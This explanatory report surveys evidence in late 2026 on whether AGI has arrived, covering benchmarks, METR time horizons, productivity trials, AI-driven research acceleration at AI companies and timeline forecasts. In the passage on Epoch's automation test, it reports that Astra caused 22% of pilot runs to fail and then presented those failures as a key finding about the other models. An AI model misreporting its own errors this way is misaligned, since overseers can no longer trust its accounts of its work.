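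ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI, and repeated this after testing Astra. The games are small worlds with fixed rules and definite goals, whereas in much of life the goals are unclear and the rules change. Walsh told Information Age that the test measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", only one part of human intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that a model can match people's efficiency without forming the same concepts or revising its guesses in the same way. This matters more for judging whether Astra thinks as people do than for judging what it can do.

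Astra's result is still important because it removes an argument against AI being close to AGI. Before September, skeptics could point to simple games that people could learn and the best models could not.

### Older tests and the Marcus–Brundage bet

The AGI Society, which has its own research conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) a week after the launch. The paper compares Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades.

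For two of the oldest proposals, the Turing test and the Lovelace test, the comparison relies on earlier models, listing "prior GPT evidence" for both. In the Lovelace test, a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. It is reasonable to expect Astra to do at least as well as its predecessors in conversation, but that is an inference, not a test result.

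The Society also says that Astra has not been directly evaluated on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Its survey includes some older, practical tests. In the coffee test, usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The robot student test would have a machine take university courses alongside people, and the employment test, proposed by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, would have it do jobs that people are paid to do. Astra has no body, so it can't attempt the coffee test by itself, but this counts against it only on definitions of AGI that include physical tasks.

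The Society included a more recent list because Marcus had referred to it in his reply to Huang. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, drew up ten tasks and bet on whether AI would manage them by the end of 2027. Success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, converting arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.

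After Astra's launch, Marcus wrote in a post reproduced in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He is a party to the bet, and his verdict has since become harder to defend. Astra learns ARC-AGI-3's games faster than people do, although commercial video games are much richer. AI has also put major new proofs into checkable form, though that falls short of doing so for any chosen proof. AI has now at least arguably succeeded at several of the ten tasks, but that is still far from eight clear successes.

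Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. This seems right for the screenplay and discovery tasks, which nearly all people would fail. Eight successes would be impressive evidence of generality, but a system could pass far fewer tasks and still match an ordinary educated adult.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The strongest evidence for the view that AGI is already here comes from research mathematics. Within days of Huang's post, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed at some point. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute named it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1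 million for a solution to each.

Another of the seven is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites Alpöge's formal version of the generalised hypothesis, which covers a much larger family of functions. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

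Neither problem had stayed open because it was obscure, which is how Quattrociocchi and colleagues had explained some of AI's earlier successes. And the Riemann hypothesis was proved, not refuted, so the result did not come from a fast, tireless search for a counterexample.

AI has now made breakthroughs in mathematics of the kind that Chen and colleagues put in the top tier of their evidence. These breakthroughs make it very hard to argue that the systems only repeat what they have read.

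One can still argue that these systems are narrower than they look. In its March paper on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation argued that reasoning models can automate any field where they have enough background knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions better than almost any other field. A model in training can try a proof, find out whether it works and try again millions of times, which is impossible with hiring decisions. The foundation also said that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach, a claim that looks much less plausible now. But its account of where progress comes fastest fits the autumn's results. If that account is right, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence about fields where nobody can check the answer.

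Brockman was talking about Astra, but according to OpenAI, a more capable internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra then wrote it in formal language and verified it. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several have done. Astra itself scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. That is an excellent result, but a much smaller achievement than solving a Millennium problem.

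Anthropic, like OpenAI, has stronger models in reserve. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research and described three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. A laboratory's released product and its best system therefore need to be judged separately. The case that AGI exists is probably stronger for the internal systems, but it is also harder to check. Outsiders can't run them on ARC-AGI-3 or ask them to count the mugs in a photograph, so the public knows how well they perform at their best but very little about the range of tasks they can handle.

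### Good at hard things, unreliable at easy ones

Brockman had singled out Astra's computer use, where its scores are good but well short of perfect. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes a task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. The AGI Society lists lower scores on other tests, including 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These figures are listed without human scores, and test designers can make a test as hard as they like, so 41.4% alone doesn't show whether Astra is worse than a person. It does show that a model can saturate one benchmark and fail more than half of another in the same month.

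Newer models have improved on this. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that it scored 5.2 points more than the September model on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments with several steps, at less than a third of the cost. Another of its results is more revealing because it reflects consistency, which employers care about and most benchmarks don't measure. On questions that require a model to find the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports, it answered 62.5% correctly on all five attempts.

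Kelly and colleagues at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* to test AI models on easy questions. It has 544 prompts, in groups of one question and three close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

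Some of that fall is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are random, it will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. People make mistakes too, and Kelly and colleagues say that a majority of people can do the tasks, not everyone. They also chose their original questions partly because at least one of five earlier models had got them wrong, so the exam shows that simple failures still exist but not how common they are in ordinary use. Even so, Walsh probably won't be proved wrong, because a newer version of Astra still gets some of these easy questions wrong.

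Pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text. But models can do better than people on some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tested judgements about where objects are in a scene, such as which of two things is closer. Astra got 94.2% right and people 87.2%, and its lead was larger on questions about whether something lay within a certain distance. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, it fits the general pattern that models and people have different weaknesses.

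### How long a task AI can finish

Most benchmarks give a percentage, and it is hard to know what that means in practice. METR tried to solve this by measuring a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

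chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* describes how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person, though people often take it to mean that an AI can work alone for two hours. The AI usually finishes much faster than the person would. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of about that length, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

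Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that horizons grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in late 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, according to METR (2026), and its uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. In May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

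On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version of its time-horizon test, with much longer tasks, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new version puts the horizon of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about one human working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

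That latest figure applies to tasks that are self-contained, with clear instructions and mostly with answers that a program can check. The people who set METR's times were also new to each task, so a week of their work might take a couple of days for someone who already knew the project. The horizon can be far shorter in other fields. In January, METR (2026) estimated that it was 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. Astra is much better at those tasks than the models of the time, so the gap may have narrowed.

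Witkin criticizes the graph more harshly in *Against the METR graph*. He argues that many of the tasks are unrealistic because they involve no other people and mistakes rarely have consequences. He also says that METR timed too few people and recruited too many of them from its own network. He concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. His objections are good reasons to distrust the exact number of hours, but they weaken the evidence for the trend less, because slow or unusual human testers would lengthen the measured time horizons of old and new models alike.

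The new version also included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did badly on them. METR asked the models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results cover only two kinds of task, but they support the suspicion that AI is furthest ahead on tasks a computer can mark.

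OpenAI's internal figures support the same conclusion. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that forecasters who extend its line make the error worse. OpenAI's figures aren't strictly comparable with METR's, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over and may choose harder ones as the models improve. But succeeding at just under half of two-to-four-hour tasks is far short of succeeding at half of tasks that take a working week, and the choice of tasks is unlikely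 to explain all of the difference.

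## Evidence from use: work, productivity and economic growth

If AI were already transformative, its effects should be visible in output per worker, in employment and in how much work companies hand over to it. By late 2026 the effects on US economic statistics were small, though they were much larger inside AI companies.

### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP, the value of everything a country produces, because companies spend money on data centres and because workers produce more when they use AI. People often confuse these two effects. Only the extra output from using AI is evidence that it is transforming the economy, since building data centres would raise GDP for a while even if they turned out to be useless.

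Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, puts US investment in data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). That is 2.5% of GDP, already more than the telecoms boom of the late 1990s reached. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a projection of $10.3 trillion in investment between 2025 and 2032. Yet Furman estimates that the buildout has raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

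Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to compare what happened with what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their computers was 1.3% of GDP above its old trend. But Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes on imports, mainly computers, which don't count towards GDP, so about one percentage point of the 1.3 drops out. Rising share prices also make shareholders richer and readier to spend, which brings the total boost to GDP to about 0.6%. Furman stresses that this estimate comes from only one model. He also thinks the share of imports could be higher, which would make the effect smaller.

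Furman calculated in 2025 that US growth in the first half of that year would have been just 0.1% at an annual rate without investment in data centres and information-processing technology, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*. Many people concluded that AI was propping up the economy, but subtracting the investment without also subtracting the imports that supply it exaggerates AI's contribution. Goldman Sachs economists later estimated that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*.

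Furman's simulation leaves out any gain from using AI, so his 0.3% doesn't measure how useful AI is. He believes such gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". He gave rough numbers at a seminar in July, which 冯 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*. US labour productivity, usually measured as output per hour of work, had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, and AI had contributed perhaps half a percentage point in total. Growth of 2.1% a year adds up to about 14% over six and a half years, so AI's share would be very small.

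Others doubt that AI had any visible part in the productivity gains. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same reporter that the gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra equipment and labour can't explain. A technological leap should show up there, but by Mihov's calculation it turned negative in 2026. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from measured productivity growth of roughly 2.5%. It finds that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for either hours worked or how hard firms were using their existing capacity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread.

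Official statistics probably miss some of AI's value, since GDP, as RAND points out, largely overlooks free digital services, including chatbots. But if machines were replacing people in most jobs, employment figures would clearly show it, even if GDP didn't.

Those figures show little so far. Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, describe the effects on the labour market as small and somewhat mixed, with some evidence that AI has affected people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. Young programmers are the usual example. Stanford University's AI Index, cited in ITmedia's *「AIが得意なのはベテラン開発者の時短だった」 若手が採られない時代に積み上がる「人材負債」*, found that the number of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 20% from its 2022 peak by September 2025, while employment of older developers rose. AI is an obvious possible cause, but Mihov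 thinks companies that blame it for layoffs are mostly correcting for hiring too many people during and after the pandemic. That doesn't obviously explain why employment of older developers rose, unless firms cut back mainly by not hiring graduates.

All this is evidence that AI had not yet become transformative by mid-2026, but it is much weaker evidence about Astra, which came out in September.

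### Trials with software developers

National statistics mix the effect of AI with everything else that happens in an economy, but a randomised trial can isolate it. METR, which also produces the time-horizon estimates, ran the best-known one in 2025. It asked 16 experienced programmers to list tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random for which tasks they could use AI. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* reports that the programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but it made them 19% slower. Afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

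The tools in that trial are now very old. In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second trial, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16, in early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same people, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

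Both of the later results are compatible with no effect. But METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that the data were only very weak evidence of how much faster developers had become. The refusals suggest that the tools had improved a lot, but the 2025 trial is a good reason not to take programmers' enthusiasm as proof that they work faster.

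METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids this problem by letting everyone use AI. METR randomly gave participants either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5, and eight hours to speed up the same program, a script for fine-tuning (giving an existing model further training). The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. That 1.8-times speed-up is a big difference between two models from the same year. But the pilot used a single task whose success is very easy to measure, and it can't show how either group would have done without AI.

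*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that AI tools raised coding productivity, but the gains did not carry through fully to software output or employment. The study covered 718 firms and 300 million records of coding, task tracking and meetings, and it estimated the tools' effects from differences in when firms adopted them. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which a colleague checks a change before the team accepts it. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of the changes.

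### Handing over the whole job

Those trials measure how much AI helps a person, whereas a system that met the definition in OpenAI's charter would do the work itself. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do this on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, jewellery design, data analysis and web development. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

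The best AI agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. Less than eight months later, Fable 5 scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The models had generous conditions, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent to criticise the work before delivery. Fable 5's budget was $150 per project, well below what the average freelancer charged. Progress was rapid, but Fable 5 still fell short of the professional on more than four projects in five. The best models of December would probably do better, since Fable 5 is older than Astra.

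The index's results are also a reason not to apply METR's time horizons outside software. Models were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. They couldn't do some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, but could finish others in minutes when a person would need hours. So even if a model can complete a week-long programming task, we can't infer what share of ordinary week-long projects it can do.

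The research group Epoch AI put Astra and several other models to a similar test. It gave them tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra and Fable 5.1 came top, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Even so, Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

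Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models Epoch tested in November, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, met its employee standard. The tasks come from a single small organisation, and Epoch had removed one, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. The scores therefore leave out work that AI has already partly taken over. Even so, the results count against Brockman's claim, at least under the charter's definition.

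### The AI companies' own research

The best evidence of large effects comes from the companies that make AI. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and argues that the public needs more information about how far AI is building its own successors.

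Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains what "led" means on the Epoch AI scale that Anthropic used. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level that counts as leading, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

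Neither figure measures how much faster the research went. Someone still has to decide what code to write and check that it works, and checking held up the firms Chen and Stratton studied. Anthropic based the 26% on internal records, such as Slack messages. It acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge on the Remote Labor Index, for example, the judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%.

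METR's 11-week study of Anthropic measured the speed of progress more directly. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

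Anthropic's staff gave a far higher estimate in informal polls, saying that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. The staff may have overestimated their gains, as the programmers of 2025 did. If their estimate was right, a twelvefold gain for individuals produced only a twofold gain for the company, and code review alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

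The estimate of a doubling has weaknesses too. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it could help competitors, so readers largely have to trust METR's judgement. The index behind the estimate covers tasks with easily checked results, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. But METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate. It accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

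At OpenAI, the gains depend heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The company also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The choice was hypothetical, but researchers who value the agents that highly probably get a lot out of them.

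### Why most other firms have gained less

Few other firms have seen anything like this. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Furman told Yicai that perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to use AI and gained a lot from it. Most haven't used it on a large scale, and some are less productive for now because they have hired people to find uses for AI, with few results so far. He expects the other firms to catch up and thinks productivity growth could rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. Over a generation that would make a country much richer, but it is far below the 10% a year that he says some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

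High spending on AI doesn't show that a customer has benefited. *Is AI governance even the right conversation?*, a blog post from around the end of May by the consultancy Thoughtworks, mentions that Uber had already used up its AI budget for 2026. Uber's use of AI therefore cost more than planned, but that doesn't show whether the results were worth the money. High spending is harder to justify for customers than for AI companies. At the prices customers pay, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and most businesses would need an enormous gain per employee to justify that.

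Before most of this evidence existed, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the large economic effects of AI would take decades, because AI methods, products based on them, and people's adoption of those products advance at different speeds. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate this position for much stronger models in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so they want researchers to work out how to test drugs faster.

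The slow code reviews and Furman's struggling firms fit this explanation. But Hong and colleagues have a simpler one, which is that AI's work isn't good enough yet. If a manager has to find and correct mistakes in every piece of work, even a flexible organisation can hand over little to AI. Both explanations predict small effects today, but they differ on what happens once AI can do a task to a professional standard. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand the task over at that point, as Epoch partly did with its charts. Kapoor and colleagues would expect hospitals, courts and large companies to take much longer than a small group of AI researchers.

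The main reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that AI which automates its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or courts to adopt it. An AI company can use a new model on the day it finishes training, without anyone else having to reorganise. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

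Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. This is compatible with METR's finding, which was about well-defined tasks. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AI can learn to choose good research questions and recognise good answers, or can make enough progress without these skills.

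Even fully automated AI research would not by itself shorten clinical trials. The models would improve faster, but much of their benefit would still depend on other people's decisions. New companies built around AI might avoid some of the delay by replacing old firms instead of waiting for them to change. AI can do harm without being widely adopted, since a criminal can use it to break into a hospital's computers whether or not the hospital uses AI itself. AI could therefore become far more dangerous while productivity figures barely moved. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they consider society's ability to withstand such harm the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

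## Evidence from forecasts and surveys: imminent or decades away?

Forecasts published in 2026 for when AI will outperform human experts range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Some of this spread comes from forecasters using different milestones, but much of it comes from disagreement about whether AI will soon do most AI research. Forecasters mainly produce timelines by extending a trend, modeling how much AI speeds up AI research, pooling many people's guesses, or surveying researchers.

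### Extending a trend

The simplest method assumes that a steadily growing measure will keep growing at the same rate, and calculates when it will reach a level that somebody equates with AGI. The usual measure is METR's time horizon. Suppose AI could take over all programming once its horizon reached one working year, about 2,000 hours. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, that would take 5.6 doublings. The horizon would get there in mid-2028 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in early 2030 if it doubled every seven months, METR's original estimate. If the horizon needed were three working years, the dates would be early 2029 and early 2031.

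Nobody knows what horizon is needed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a huge weakness of the method and add that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. The estimated growth rate has also risen, from about 3.3 times a year to about ten times, according to *METR Time Horizons*. When METR first published the trend in 2025, many people took it as confirmation that AGI was less than five years away. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected that the trend said little about AGI and was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The latter point is weaker now that the horizon doubles about twice as often.

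The shape of the curve matters even more. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling, which is three years if the first takes 3.6 months. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the blogger titotal, attacked an earlier set of forecasts partly for relying on this kind of curve.

An older version of the method uses computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a system that matches a human brain, and when somebody could afford it. Tom Davidson later added the effect of AI helping with AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander thinks Cotra's guesses about the computing needed have held up well, but even 2043 now feels late to him. If he's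 right on both counts, the main error was probably in the estimates of how fast computing power and algorithms would improve.

### Modelling the speed-up from AI

If AI makes its own developers faster, a straight extrapolation will give dates that are too late. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has done the most detailed public work on this. In August 2026 it set out a simple version of its model, which starts from "uplift", the number of times faster that programmers work with AI than without it:

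uplift − 1 = (today's uplift − 1) × 2^(t ÷ d)

Here *t* is the time from now and *d* is how long the gain takes to double. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2 and that the gain doubled every five months. He thought AI could replace human programmers at an uplift of about 20. The gain would then have to rise from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028.

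The answer depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. METR's later trial with developers suggested a figure between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks that is too low. At 1.2, the same formula gives May 2029. But Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be as well off without AI if its technical staff each worked four hours for every hour they work now. Redwood, an AI safety research nonprofit, thinks this is very unlikely.

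Kokotajlo agrees that the staff probably exaggerate but points out that a constant exaggeration doesn't affect how fast the gain is growing. But staff may exaggerate more as they grow more enthusiastic, which may explain part of the rise from 4 in April to 12 in October.

The model also depends on an assumption about delays that AI can't remove. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the group's earlier forecasts, expects everything to happen much later because real experiments can take weeks, months or years to give results. These delays affect AI research less than medicine because most AI experiments run on computers, but researchers still have to wait for long training runs to finish.

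### The AI Futures Project's November update

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic, the group brought its forecasts forward sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.
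- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

All of them now think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. This range shows how much their individual estimates differ, so it doesn't mean the group is confident the true chance lies inside it.

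METR's study was the biggest single reason for the change. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, which is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. AI alone had therefore made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast, which matches the group's figure. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

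The group then used several methods to estimate when an SAR would arrive. One relied on "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running.

| Method | When an SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
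| Extend the growing gain in research speed per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improvement | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's own model, keeping only the simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from the same company over the same year, and some use the same staff surveys. If Anthropic's recent progress was unusual for some temporary reason, they will all be wrong in the same direction. The February 2027 result is particularly odd because it comes from a model that had turned out to be badly wrong overall, using only the small share of its simulations that were right. The group offers some explanations for the model's failure but reaches no strong conclusion.

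The 1.7 estimate is also uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the data, and is 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

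If progress has accelerated by a factor of 1.4 and AI still accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3. According to thezvi, that is the top of the range that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected for this year, so the result would be much less surprising. However, METR prefers a figure of about two, and even 1.3 would mean that AI is speeding up its own development.

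Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed some other explanations in the spring, when progress first seemed to jump. Anthropic might just have been catching up with its rivals, or it might have trained an unusually large model. That would bring future progress forward, but the pace couldn't last. METR has since ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, which makes the second explanation much less likely.

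Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

For all its dates, the group assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. This is a large assumption because, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic's chief executive had already called for a voluntary slowdown, with the support of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The dates are therefore estimates of what is technically possible, and the group would presumably welcome slower progress.

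### How far the group's dates have moved

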